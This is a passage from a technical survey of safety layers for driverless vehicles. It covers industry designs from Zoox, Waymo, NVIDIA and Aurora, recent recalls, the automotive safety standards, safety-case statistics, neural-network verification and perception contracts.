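This drawback would be smaller if the lane information came from outside the mission layer's network. The safety layer could use a map with a separate, verified estimate of the vehicle's position, or accept lane lines only if they pass a simple check against the camera image, as in the lane certificates of Chow and colleagues. When either source was unavailable, the safety layer could go back to treating every nearby obstacle as if it were in the vehicle's lane.

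## Safety layers in vehicles on the road and in the standards

If a safety layer uses lane estimates from a neural network, its guarantee depends on that network. Companies that run driverless vehicles or sell the software for them must also choose whether their safety layers will rely on learned components. Several describe a second layer that checks a learned driving system. At least two of these layers contain learned components, and none of the descriptions includes a proof of which obstacles the layer will always detect.

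### What the companies have built

The system most similar to Perception Simplex is at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. In a summary of its safety case, Zoox (2026) describes a main driving system with the usual stages, plus an extra layer that checks the planned trajectory for collisions "using its own perception and algorithms". This layer can intervene if the trajectory is unsafe. Its separate perception may detect an obstacle that the main system has missed. Because it checks the trajectory instead of comparing two lists of detected obstacles, it could also act when both systems have detected the obstacle but the plan is bad. The decision rule in Perception Simplex does nothing in that case, which is why it would probably not have helped at Tempe.

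However, the Zoox layer contains neural networks. Zoox's *Software Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement for testing its Collision Avoidance System, describes software that runs in parallel with the main AI and processes raw sensor data with "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning". Any guarantee would depend on how the two are combined. If the vehicle brakes when either one reports an obstacle, the geometric algorithm's limits still hold, and the network can only add detections and false alarms. If the network can dismiss the geometric algorithm's detections, for example to avoid braking for steam, one wrong classification can make the layer ignore a real obstacle. Zoox does not explain which arrangement it uses or how the system intervenes.

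Waymo also checks each trajectory before the vehicle follows it. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the checker as a separate, AI-based system that compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws. Even if the limits are strict, a rule about keeping clear of obstacles depends on a complete and accurate list of obstacles.

Waymo's earlier post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), suggests where that list comes from. The learned decoder that generates the trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation", and the model outputs explicit objects partly so that the vehicle can run safety checks while driving. If the validation layer relies on those objects, a trailer missing from the list would also be missing from the check. Waymo calls the layer independent, and it may have its own perception,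 but neither post describes any or names the sensors the layer uses.

NVIDIA's driving software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end model for the core driving and a "parallel classical safety stack" that is meant to provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief shows the Simplex pattern, with guardrails that send the controls either a validated plan from the end-to-end model or a fallback plan. The CLA's system is Level 2, so a driver still has to watch the road.

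NVIDIA describes the guardrails for robotaxis as deterministic, rule-based functions and includes automatic emergency braking in the same layer. Rule-based decisions can still depend on learned perception. The layer also contains perception software that models the surroundings. NVIDIA's safety report describes a general perception module that does this with both deep learning and conventional signal processing, but it is unclear whether the safety stack uses the same module.

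NVIDIA says that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD found its operating system met the strictest level of the main automotive safety standard, and that TÜV Rheinland assessed its driving software against UN requirements for complex electronic systems. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, named the CLA its best performer of 2025, partly for functions such as emergency braking. A certified operating system can protect a safety program's memory and processor time from other faulty programs, which addresses part of the timing assumption in Perception Simplex, but it does not affect whether the safety program detects a trailer.

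Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, builds its rules into the planner. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls these rules "invariants". One example is the requirement to stop at a red light. The planner learns from expert drivers how to behave within these rules. In a separate post, Aurora describes a design in which one part of the planner proposes a broad set of possible behaviours and another ranks them. An invariant can reject a bad proposal but cannot detect an obstacle missed by Aurora's perception system, which relies on deep learning.

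Two other features of Aurora's system address weaknesses in Perception Simplex. The software continually assesses the range and quality of the sensors' signals, and the lorry can clean a dirty sensor, slow down or pull over. A safety layer needs such a check in fog. Aurora's long-range LiDAR also measures relative speed directly, at distances of more than 450 m according to the company. A verified version of that measurement could supply the speeds needed for a proof about moving traffic.

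### What recent failures look like

Bansal and colleagues chose missed obstacles because of crashes between 2016 and 2019. More recent cases come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that oversees vehicle recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which Zoox submitted, concerns a missed person. A set of documents that NHTSA published for another Zoox recall concerns the opposite mistake. Three Waymo cases complete a small and unsystematic sample:

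| Case | What happened | Could an obstacle-existence monitor have acted? |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox recall, May 2025 | A stopped or very slow vehicle could set off without continuing to detect a person lying beside it | Yes, if its sensors covered the area beside the vehicle |
| Waymo recall, May 2025 | Vehicles hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Sometimes, depending on the barrier's thickness |
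| Waymo recall, December 2025 | Vehicles could drive past stopped school buses | No |
| Waymo investigation, January 2026 | A vehicle hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car | Probably not in time |
| Zoox recall, 2025 | In 2024, a test vehicle wrongly anticipated a collision and braked too hard, and a motorcycle hit it from behind | No |

The person beside the Zoox vehicle is the clearest example of a missed obstacle, but Perception Simplex could not guarantee detection either, because the person is inside the blind zone of a roof-mounted LiDAR. When a nearby person disappears from the vehicle's list of detected objects, a simple precaution would be to keep the vehicle still until its sensors confirm that the space is empty.

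Waymo's collisions with barriers also fit the original concern, since the barriers were stationary and in plain view. The detector could still miss a thin horizontal bar, because the bar can lie between two beams. A broad metal gate would be much easier to detect.

The school-bus failures were different. In the incident that led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025, the Waymo vehicle stopped and then drove around the front of the bus. It had evidently detected the bus but broke the rule against passing while children may be crossing. A monitor that checks trajectories against traffic law is suited to this failure, provided it has input showing that the bus's stop signals are on.

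Waymo reported that its vehicle braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child in the January 2026 collision near a school in Santa Monica, California. Braking at 7.5 m/s², the vehicle would have needed roughly another half metre to stop. A second detector with the same view could have gained that distance only by reacting slightly faster. Driving more slowly past the parked car would have been a more reliable way to gain it.

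The motorcycle crash shows that a needless intervention can be dangerous. A comparison of obstacle lists would have found nothing wrong, because the motorcycle was real. An oversensitive safety layer could cause more such crashes. Topan, Anand and colleagues give an illustrative target of one false emergency braking at high speed per 10,000 hours in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*. For a detector with ten scans a second, that is one false braking per 360 million scans.

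Some hazards do not look like obstacles. Floodwater is flat, so an algorithm that detects steep surfaces would classify it as road or receive no reflection from it. In a work zone, a row of cones can close a lane even though there is nothing solid between the cones. Missed obstacles are still a problem in this sample, but a monitor that detects only obstacles would leave much of the sample unaddressed.

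### What the safety standards require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and controllability (1 to 3, where 3 means that people can rarely avoid the harm). The standard uses a table to convert these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level. Totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management (QM).

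A failure to brake for an obstacle can kill and can occur on almost any trip, and a driverless car has no driver to correct it, so the hazard would normally score 10. If an attentive driver could usually take over, the controllability rating might fall to 2, which would lower the hazard to ASIL C.

The standard lets engineers split an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, as C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. The last split suits a safety layer because the mission layer then needs only QM, but the safety layer has to satisfy the whole requirement alone. Perception Simplex might do this if the requirement is to avoid stationary, car-sized obstacles below 60 km/h in clear weather, but it could not if the requirement includes a person lying in the road at that speed.

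The two elements also need freedom from interference, which means that a fault in one cannot make the other violate a safety requirement. Software can interfere by taking too much processor time, overwriting memory, or sending wrong or late messages. Independence is a stronger condition because it also requires that no single cause can make both elements fail. In Perception Simplex, both layers may read the same LiDAR, so a broken LiDAR could disable both. The engineers would have to develop the LiDAR to ASIL D or add another sensor.

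This condition is stricter than the admission rule in Synergistic Simplex, which checks only for a chain of dependence between two functions. A common-cause analysis would also examine the encoder shared by the lane and obstacle outputs of TransFuser++, and would almost certainly reject the claim that the two outputs are independent.

ISO 26262 does not cover the failure that started this line of work, because a network that runs exactly as programmed and still misses a white trailer has not malfunctioned. ISO 21448, "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers functions that are inadequate even when they work as designed, and the conditions that expose the inadequacy, such as fog or low sun. Engineers have to find those conditions, reduce the risk and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from conditions nobody has found yet. NVIDIA says that perception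 failures must be "sufficiently rare".

Simple algorithms also need this analysis. Depth Clustering, for example, can miss a low obstacle even when its code has no errors. The detectability model for Depth Clustering already provides much of the analysis.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two standards to machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional type of ISO document, and covers the safety requirements for a learned component, the data used to train and test it, and the argument that its errors do not create unreasonable risk.

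Bansal and colleagues justify their admission rule by claiming that safety standards generally bar safety functions from using unverified outputs. This is correct, but it does not amount to a ban on learned outputs. Under ISO 26262, a safety function cannot rely on an input whose source lacks evidence at the required level, whether that source is a neural network or a hand-written program. The function can still read such an input if it checks the input well enough, or if no input value could make the function unsafe. Developers can use ISO/PAS 8800 to assemble evidence for a learned component, and that evidence can be statistical. "Verified" in the standards therefore means something weaker than "proved" does in Theorem 4, and a layer like Waymo's could in principle satisfy the standards without a deterministic guarantee.

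Monitors that account for other drivers' behavior, such as Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, need assumptions as well as evidence. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, describes the kinds of assumptions such models should include but does not specify their values.

### Safety cases

Developers combine all of this in a safety case. Aurora defines it as a logical argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Developers start with a broad claim, for example that a lorry is acceptably safe on one motorway route, and divide it into smaller claims about perception, brakes, maintenance and so on until they have evidence for each one. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries have long used the same method.

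UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published by Underwriters Laboratories in 2020, centers on the safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe. The standard lists topics the argument must address, including machine learning, and requires independent assessment. It does not set a maximum crash rate or require any particular design, so a developer could satisfy it with or without a separate safety layer.

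The United Nations has prepared a regulation that would make safety cases a legal requirement for automated driving in countries that apply it. The draft also requires audits of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. Its benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A UN working party approved the text in January 2026 and sent it to its parent forum, which planned to vote in June. UN vehicle regulations take effect about six months after countries receive formal notice of their adoption, so this one could take effect around the start of 2027 at the earliest. The existing UN Regulation No. 157 covers only automated lane keeping. The United States is not part of the agreement under which the UN issues these regulations, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

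A safety case does not guarantee its conclusion the way a proof does. The vehicle must stop in time if the premises of Theorem 4 are true, but it may pass every test in a safety case and still be unsafe, because the tests may not represent the road or the simulator may be wrong. The conclusion of a safety case also requires judgement. At Waymo, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Schnelle (2023) make "absence of unreasonable risk" the top-level goal, and no calculation can settle which risks are reasonable.

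An argument of this kind has to extrapolate a long way. Topan and colleagues aim for no more than one fatality in $10^7$ to $10^8$ hours. To demonstrate that rate by driving alone, at 95% confidence, a thousand vehicles driving 20 hours a day would need roughly four years without a fatality for the easier target and 41 for the harder one. Waymo's 200 million miles are now approaching the 275 million that Chow and colleagues cited, but its software has changed many times over that distance.

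Developers fill the gap with simulation. Zoox searches simulated scenarios for the conditions most likely to cause a collision, weights the results by how often its fleet meets those conditions, and replays recorded drives through new software. It combines the resulting estimates with those for hardware faults and mistakes by remote staff to predict the number of miles per collision, injury and fatality. The prediction has to meet a target "significantly safer" than human driving. The Next Web (2026) points out that Zoox does not disclose how much safer the target is or what its fleet currently achieves.

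In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), a company representative cites 3 million miles of real driving to justify high confidence in the predictions. This confidence is plausible for minor collisions, which happen often enough to count. But driving 3 million miles without a fatality shows only that the fatality rate is probably below one per million miles, a limit about 100 times the average rate for American drivers. The prediction for fatal crashes therefore depends almost entirely on the simulations and the assumptions behind them.

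Independence is often the weakest of these assumptions. One of NVIDIA's sample requirements allows a robotaxi's cameras one obstacle error relevant to lane changes every 10,000 hours. If a LiDAR detector had the same error rate, each error lasted one second, and the two detectors failed independently, they would miss an obstacle together about once in 180 billion hours. If 1% of the camera errors had a cause that also affected the LiDAR, the detectors would fail together about once in a million hours, or about 180,000 times as often. Not every joint error would kill someone.

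A good average safety record can also hide a concentration of risk. Topan and colleagues repeat an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which a vehicle is safer than human drivers overall but most of its crashes involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. Zoox acknowledges that its own metric gives little weight to very rare situations, so it also requires its robotaxi to do at least as well as an ordinary human driver in a set of such scenarios.

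How much an outside assessment helps depends on what the assessor examines. For NVIDIA's planned Level 4 system, TÜV Rheinland assessed the safety management planning and the strategy for verification and testing. That can establish that the company intends to collect the right evidence, but not that the finished vehicle is safe, since the evidence comes later.

A theorem about a safety layer could serve in a safety case as evidence for one narrow claim, that the vehicle stops for certain missed obstacles under certain conditions. Each condition would then become a claim that needs its own evidence, such as range measurements in fog for the LiDAR and braking tests on wet roads for the speed limit.

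## What end-to-end verification would require

End-to-end verification needs a theorem about the whole vehicle as it moves, not only about its safety layer, and somebody has to state that theorem before anyone can prove it. Let $E$ be the set of situations that satisfy stated assumptions about the road, the weather and other road users. In one such situation, let $B(t)$ be the area of road that the vehicle occupies at time $t$, $O(t)$ the area that obstacles occupy, and $v(t)$ the vehicle's speed. A plausible safety property is

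$$v(t)>0\;\Rightarrow\;B(t)\cap O(t)=\varnothing\qquad\text{for every situation in }E\text{ and every time }t.$$

In words, the vehicle never touches an obstacle while it is moving. A vehicle that never moves has this property, so a useful specification must also require progress. The property fails if a lorry hits the moving vehicle from behind. The vehicle's software cannot rule this out, so $E$ has to limit what other drivers do. Theorem 4 of *Perception Simplex* covers the special case in which every obstacle is stationary, large enough for the detector and missing from the mission layer's list.

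$O(t)$ is where the obstacles actually are, which may differ from where the software estimates them to be. The proof therefore has to cover every step from sensing the obstacles to applying the brakes.

### From sensor to brake

| Link | A strong existing result | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Equations for a sensor's range in clear or murky air | That every surface on real roads returns a usable reading |
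| Perception | The detectability model for one LiDAR algorithm | The algorithm's later steps, and any network over all road scenes |
| Prediction | Regions that others can reach, given limits on their acceleration | That people stay within those limits |
| Planning | Online checks that each step leaves a safe stop available | Behaviour that has no formal definition, such as yielding |
| Control | Proofs for learned controllers with a few state variables | The same for a full model of a car and its tyres |
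| Actuation | The stopping distance for a given deceleration | The deceleration available on the present surface |
| Timing | The response-time test for tasks that share a processor | True worst-case running times for the whole stack |
| Hardware | Verified low-level software, such as the seL4 kernel | That the chips and wires beneath it keep working |

Control has some of the most complete verification results because its inputs are a few physical quantities with known limits. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026), a research agenda, cites a 2019 study that verified learned controllers, including one for emergency braking, together with a mathematical model of the machine. An annual competition for neural-network verifiers now includes similar tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition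 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set with two to six state variables, in which the verifier has to show that a controller keeps the system safe starting from any allowed state.

No proof can prevent hardware failures such as a broken wire, so engineers can only make them rare. For the strictest safety level, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours, or about 3 billion miles at 30 mph. Even a complete proof of the software would therefore leave a small risk of dangerous hardware failure.

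### How one link limits the conclusion

Verifying all eight links together is infeasible, so engineers give each component a contract with an assumption $A_i$ and a guarantee $G_i$. They then prove that $G_i$ holds whenever $A_i$ does. The proofs can be combined only if each guarantee, together with the assumptions about the world, implies the next component's assumption.

Here is such a chain for a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle that its mission layer has missed. The figures come from the simulated LiDAR in the *Perception Simplex* experiments, corrected using the earlier analysis.

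| Link | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Clear air and reflective surfaces | Every beam returns a distance within 2 cm of the truth |
| Detection | The sensing guarantee, and an obstacle at least 0.75 m high and 37 cm wide | A report by 21.2 m from the sensor, with the distance at most 1.2 m too long |
| Decision | The detection guarantee | A brake command within 0.15 s |
| Braking | The command, and a dry, level road | Deceleration of 7.5 m/s² |

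The bumper is 2 m ahead of the sensor, so the vehicle has 21.2 − 2 − 1.2 = 18.0 m to stop. It travels 2.25 m before the brakes act and 15 m while braking, which leaves 0.75 m to spare.

If a wet road limits deceleration to 5 m/s², the vehicle hits the obstacle at 8.2 m/s, even though sensing, detection and decision have all met their contracts.

A link that usually works but has no proof limits the conclusion too. The detection link is one, because the existing theorem shows only that the algorithm labels a point on the obstacle as "not ground", and later steps could still discard it. The strongest available conclusion is therefore that the vehicle stops *if* those steps keep the obstacle. Suppose tests show that they fail in at most one encounter in 1,000. The chance of a collision is no more than the sum of the links' chances of failure,

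$$P(\text{collision})\le p_{\text{sensing}}+p_{\text{detection}}+p_{\text{decision}}+p_{\text{braking}},$$

which is 0.1% even if the other three are zero. More proofs about the brakes would not lower it.

A system can also fail when two components are each proved correct but interpret a shared value differently. If an engineer passes the detector's distance to the stopping calculation without subtracting the 2 m to the bumper, the calculation overestimates the available distance by more than the whole margin. Zheng and colleagues want engineers to verify the interfaces between components as well, including units, coordinates and how long a value stays valid.

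### Verifying the networks directly

The most direct way to close the gap in perception is to prove properties of the network itself. A verifier takes a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property of the output, then tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find an input that violates it.

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each layer can produce from the ranges of the previous layer. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes bound propagation as a conservative approximation. The true output always lies within the calculated range, but that range may be far too wide.

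Take a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two units of the most common type, which pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

Suppose the property is $y\le1.5$. Each unit can reach 1, so interval propagation gives an upper limit of 2, which is too loose to prove the property. But $y$ never exceeds 1, because the two units can't both be positive.

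Better verifiers keep track of how the units depend on the input. If a unit's input $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output never rises above a straight line:

$$\max(0,z)\le\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

Here the lines are $(x+1)/2$ for $h_1$ and $(1-x)/2$ for $h_2$. When the verifier adds them, $x$ cancels and the upper limit is exactly 1, which proves the property.

In larger networks, the straight-line bounds are often too loose. The verifier then picks a unit whose input could be positive or negative and treats each sign as a separate case, in which the unit is exactly linear. This method, called branch and bound, can produce more than a billion cases from thirty undecided units, but good verifiers avoid most of them by discarding whole groups at once. Bansal and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, so probably no method is fast in every case.

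Neural network verifiers have become very good at the benchmark tasks they are tested on. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight participating teams, and the 2026 competition ranked 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. One set of tasks uses 45 networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, each with 300 units. Some of those tasks originally took days, and the time limit is now 116 seconds. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters.

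Bansal and colleagues wrote in 2026 that these methods do not scale to the networks in modern driving software. That is still fair, though you can no longer tell from parameter counts alone. The classifier had only 18 tasks, some of which allowed a change to just one pixel. The competition's object detector is a cut-down version of YOLO, a well-known design, and takes images 52 pixels square. The verifier has to show that at least one box still identifies the same object after small changes to the image.

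Networks that are easy to verify are also less accurate. Six of the competition's networks were specially trained to make proofs possible. One of them correctly classified 83.5% of a set of small photographs into ten classes, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% of the photographs would stay correctly classified if every colour value changed by up to 2 parts in 255. For a network built to withstand changes of 8 parts in 255, the figures were about 58% and 35%.

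Verification reaches a similar limit on dashcam images. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) describes two six-layer networks, one to detect objects and one to choose an action, both over 96% accurate. Across five increasing sizes of change to the image, the share of test cases that passed verification was 96.8%, 92.7%, 82.6%, 6.2% and zero. Some of that drop may come from loose bounds in the verification rather than real mistakes by the networks, but either way their robustness to the larger changes remains unproven.

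### Why "every pedestrian is detected" is not a provable property

The main obstacle to end-to-end verification is defining the set of inputs, and faster verifiers would not solve that. To prove that a network detects every pedestrian within 30 m, an engineer has to write a formula that describes every possible image containing such a pedestrian. Nobody knows how to write that formula, and anyone who did could use it as the detector instead of the network.

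Competition tasks therefore use small regions around existing images. In one set, the verifier must determine whether a classifier gives the same answer when an indoor camera moves slightly, for instance by a hundredth of a millimetre. A camera on a car at 15 m/s covers that distance in less than a microsecond. Proofs for small regions around a million photographs of pedestrians would not show that the classifier recognises a pedestrian in a new photograph outside those regions.

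A possible way around this is to have a second network generate the images. In another set of tasks, the input is a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A generator turns these into a picture of a car at that distance, and the verifier checks that a second part of the network estimates the distance correctly. The five numbers have known limits, so they make a suitable input set. But the proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, and testing would again have to establish whether those include everything a real camera might record.

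The verifier is also part of the trusted base. The organisers of the 2026 competition counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. They can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a claimed proof, so they discover a false one only if another tool finds a counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, took its developers two months to create with an AI programming assistant. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it, but nobody has verified the code behind its 1,947 claimed proofs. The competition's long-term goal is for every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Many verifiers also reason about exact numbers, while a vehicle's processor rounds them, so an answer very close to the limit can be different on the road.

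### Bounding the perception error

An engineer can instead leave the network unproved and specify a limit on its errors, called a perception contract. The contract might require that an obstacle at distance $d$ always appears on the list, with an estimated distance $\hat d$ of no more than $d+\varepsilon$. The engineer then proves that the vehicle is safe with *any* estimates that satisfy the contract. This proof covers the full loop from perception to motion and back without any analysis of the network.

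In a simple version, the vehicle receives an estimate every $\tau$ seconds and keeps its speed only if

$$\hat d-\varepsilon\ge v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$ maintains its speed only if $\hat d - \varepsilon \ge v\tau + v^2/(2a)$, where $\hat d$ is a network's estimate of the distance to the obstacle, $\varepsilon$ is the largest overestimate assumed possible, $\tau$ is the time between estimates, and $a$ is the braking deceleration. Otherwise it brakes until it stops. If the inequality holds, the true distance is at least the right-hand side, so the vehicle still has its full braking distance when the next estimate arrives. The same argument applies at every later step. At 15 m/s, with $\tau=0.1$ s, $a=7.5$ m/s² and $\varepsilon=1.6$ m, the vehicle must brake once the estimate falls below 18.1 m. This proof assumes that the network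 never overestimates the distance by more than $\varepsilon$. If the network overestimates by 4 m, the proof no longer applies, and the vehicle may start braking only 12.6 m from the obstacle and hit it at 6 m/s.

The engineer can also run the calculation backwards to find how much error the vehicle can tolerate. If the vehicle brakes when the estimated distance is 20 m, it can tolerate an overestimate of 3.5 m, which gives the perception team a target based on physics rather than a benchmark.

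The team estimates $\varepsilon$ statistically, by driving past obstacles whose true positions it knows from a more accurate instrument and recording the errors. Errors grow with distance and differ between sun and rain, so a single limit for all conditions would be too loose for most of them. Zheng and colleagues point to work that uses conformal prediction to set limits that vary with the vehicle's state. In effect, the team takes a high percentile of the errors in each range of distances.

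The resulting contract holds most of the time, but the exceptions add up. A two-second approach to an obstacle involves 20 readings at ten per second. If each reading has a 1% chance of breaking the contract, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 20%. Reducing the figure for the whole approach to one in a million would require a limit of one in 20 million for each reading, and about 20 million labelled readings for every range of conditions. The team could instead score each approach by its largest error, which would reduce the requirement to about a million labelled approaches.

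The data also depend on the controller. If engineers make the vehicle brake later, it sees more obstacles at close range and high speed, so its errors may no longer resemble the ones the team measured.

### Extending the safety layer to other faults

The Illinois group (Bansal and colleagues) plans to extend the safety layer one type of fault at a time, adding each type only when a verifiable algorithm exists for the task. Some types of fault are closer to having such an algorithm than others.

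**Moving obstacles** are the nearest, because the layer mainly needs a reliable speed. Two LiDAR readings of the same surface, 0.1 seconds apart and each within 2 cm, give the speed to within 0.4 m/s. But nothing guarantees that both readings hit the same part of the same object. If the only guarantee is the detector's permitted distance error of 1.2 m, the speed could be wrong by 12 m/s. Radar avoids the problem by measuring speed directly. A wave of frequency $f_0$ that reflects off an object approaching at speed $v$ returns with its frequency raised by

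$$\Delta f=\frac{2vf_0}{c},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For a 77 GHz radar and a closing speed of 10 m/s, that is about 5 kHz. It shows only motion along the line of sight, so a pedestrian crossing at a right angle, as at Tempe, adds almost nothing to the shift.

Verifying that a car stays in its lane requires a verified position on a verified map. A car 1.8 m wide in the centre of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m of clearance on each side, so the guaranteed bound on position error has to be well below that.

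Traffic signals are harder because LiDAR distances do not show which lamp is lit. The safety layer could treat every light on its map as red until a simple camera check confirms green. It would then never have to recognise red, but it could still mistake the neighbouring lane's green arrow for its own. A digitally signed radio message from the traffic light would remove the need for the camera, but only at junctions with a transmitter.

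**Object type** is the furthest from being verifiable, because nobody has a rule for recognising a pedestrian. Until such a rule exists, the safety layer has to assume that any object could move fast.

To make the layer less dependent on LiDAR, Bansal and colleagues want one detectability model that covers several types of sensor. Each sensor needs its own error analysis. A stereo camera, for example, finds distance from the shift $s$ of an object between two images. If the cameras are $b$ metres apart, with focal length $f$ in pixels, the distance is $D=fb/s$ and a small error $\delta s$ in the shift causes a distance error of about

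$$\delta D=\frac{D^2}{fb}\,\delta s.$$

With $f=1{,}500$ and $b=0.3$ m, a quarter-pixel error produces a depth error of 0.2 m at 21 m and 2 m at 60 m. The formula also assumes that the software has matched the right pixels, which is difficult on a plain white trailer because it has very little visible detail.

If the layer brakes when *either* sensor reports an obstacle, the guarantee fails only where both sensors' conditions fail, for instance in fog that also hides something from radar. However, the layer also brakes for false alarms from either sensor. Requiring both sensors to agree, as the Delray Beach car did, reduces false alarms, but the guarantee then fails wherever either sensor's conditions fail.

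New rules can also conflict. A rule to brake for missed obstacles and a rule never to stop on a railway crossing may each be correct alone, but they need an order of priority when an obstacle is just beyond the rails. The combined rules must also be proved correct, and each addition makes the safety layer larger and harder to trust.

### Miles without a fatality

Whatever remains unproved leaves a risk that only statistics can bound. Suppose fatal crashes occur at random at a constant rate, and a fleet has $k$ of them in $n$ miles. The highest rate $\lambda$ compatible with that record at 95% confidence satisfies

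$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}e^{-\lambda n}\frac{(\lambda n)^i}{i!}=0.05.$$

For $k=0$ this gives the $3/\lambda$ miles from the start. The table applies it to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, counting one death per fatal crash:

| Fatal crashes during the test | Miles needed to support the human rate | Miles needed to support a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 2.75 billion |
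| 1 | 435 million | 4.35 billion |
| 2 | 578 million | 5.78 billion |

A thousand vehicles that each drive 100,000 miles a year would need almost three years without a fatal crash to support a claim that they match the human rate of fatal crashes, and more than 27 years to support a claim of one-tenth that rate.

A proven safety layer does not shorten the test, because the calculation uses only miles and crashes. It does raise the chance of passing. A vehicle exactly as dangerous as a human driver has a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a fatal crash. If the safety layer prevents 60% of that vehicle's fatal crashes, the chance rises to 30%, and if it prevents 90%, the chance rises to 74%.

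Dividing the risk between the layers looks more promising. Suppose the mission layer misses a dangerous obstacle once every 100,000 miles, and the safety layer fails in one of every 1,000 such cases. The vehicle is then unprotected once every 100 million miles. But to support a safety-layer failure rate of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, engineers need about 3,000 real misses in which the safety layer never fails, which takes about 300 million miles of driving.

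Engineers can avoid those miles only by testing the safety layer separately, on recordings of obstacles in general, and 3,000 of those are easy to collect. This works only if the obstacles that the networks miss are no harder for the LiDAR to detect than any others. A dark, low object on a wet night may be hard for both. Evidence for the assumption has to come from the rare obstacles that the mission layer actually missed.

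One advantage of testing the safety layer separately is that the evidence lasts. Developers can leave that layer unchanged for years, whereas each change to the mission layer weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

### Rules that nobody has written down

All of these methods need a statement of what the vehicle should do. "Do not hit anything" is fairly easy to formalise, but much of driving isn't. Zheng and colleagues call this the specification bottleneck. Their example is "maintain a safe distance", which has no precise meaning until somebody specifies the context.

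Yielding at a junction is harder still. A strict rule might forbid the vehicle to enter if a car with priority could arrive before it has left. If the vehicle needs 4 seconds to cross and the other car is approaching at 15 m/s, the gap has to be at least 60 m. On a busy road, the vehicle might never get to cross. Human drivers accept smaller gaps and expect the other driver to slow down slightly. A looser rule could allow entry if the other car would have to brake at no more than 2 m/s², which reduces the gap to 44 m if the other driver reacts instantly. Both rules are precise enough for a proof. But traffic law generally doesn't specify this braking limit, so the proof would only show that the vehicle meets its manufacturer's definition of yielding.

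Gestures are a harder case, because the formula must include a term such as "the officer is signalling stop", and the only known test for that is another neural network. A cautious vehicle can ignore a driver who waves it through, though this causes some annoyance, but it must obey a police officer who holds up a hand at a green light. A rule against ever passing a red light would also be wrong, since the same officer may wave traffic through one.

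Zheng and colleagues suggest that large language models could draft formal rules from traffic law, with other programs checking the drafts. One system they cite, TARGET, translates traffic rules into a small formal language, checks the result and builds simulated test drives from it. This is useful for testing but helps less with the bottleneck, because a program can check whether a rule is well formed and consistent, but not whether it matches the law's meaning. Zheng and colleagues accept that a generated formula can be valid and still omit an important exception, so people have to review it.

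### End-to-end driving models

A safety layer that checks obstacle coverage is harder to attach to an end-to-end driving model, because the model may not output the list of obstacles the check needs. Bansal and colleagues describe their later design as independent of the type of model. That is true of the final override, since any system's brake command can pass through a safety layer. But the links that make the design less disruptive also require a lane estimate and a planner that accepts constraints.

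A simpler layer can do without the list by braking whenever an obstacle in the vehicle's path comes within stopping distance, whether or not the model has detected it. This need not cause constant interventions. A vehicle slowing gently for a queue, at 3 m/s², is travelling at 10.4 m/s when it is 18 m from the last car. Hard braking could stop it in about 9 m, so the layer would not intervene. However, this simpler layer could not defer to the mission layer in cases like the deer.

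On balance, end-to-end models strengthen the case for a separate safety layer, because they weaken the alternatives. A perception contract limits the error in an intermediate quantity such as distance, which an end-to-end model may not produce. Direct verification has to relate images to steering, and the set of images it must cover is still undefined. The separate layer should check the planned path or the vehicle's motion rather than depend on a list that the model produces only as a by-product.

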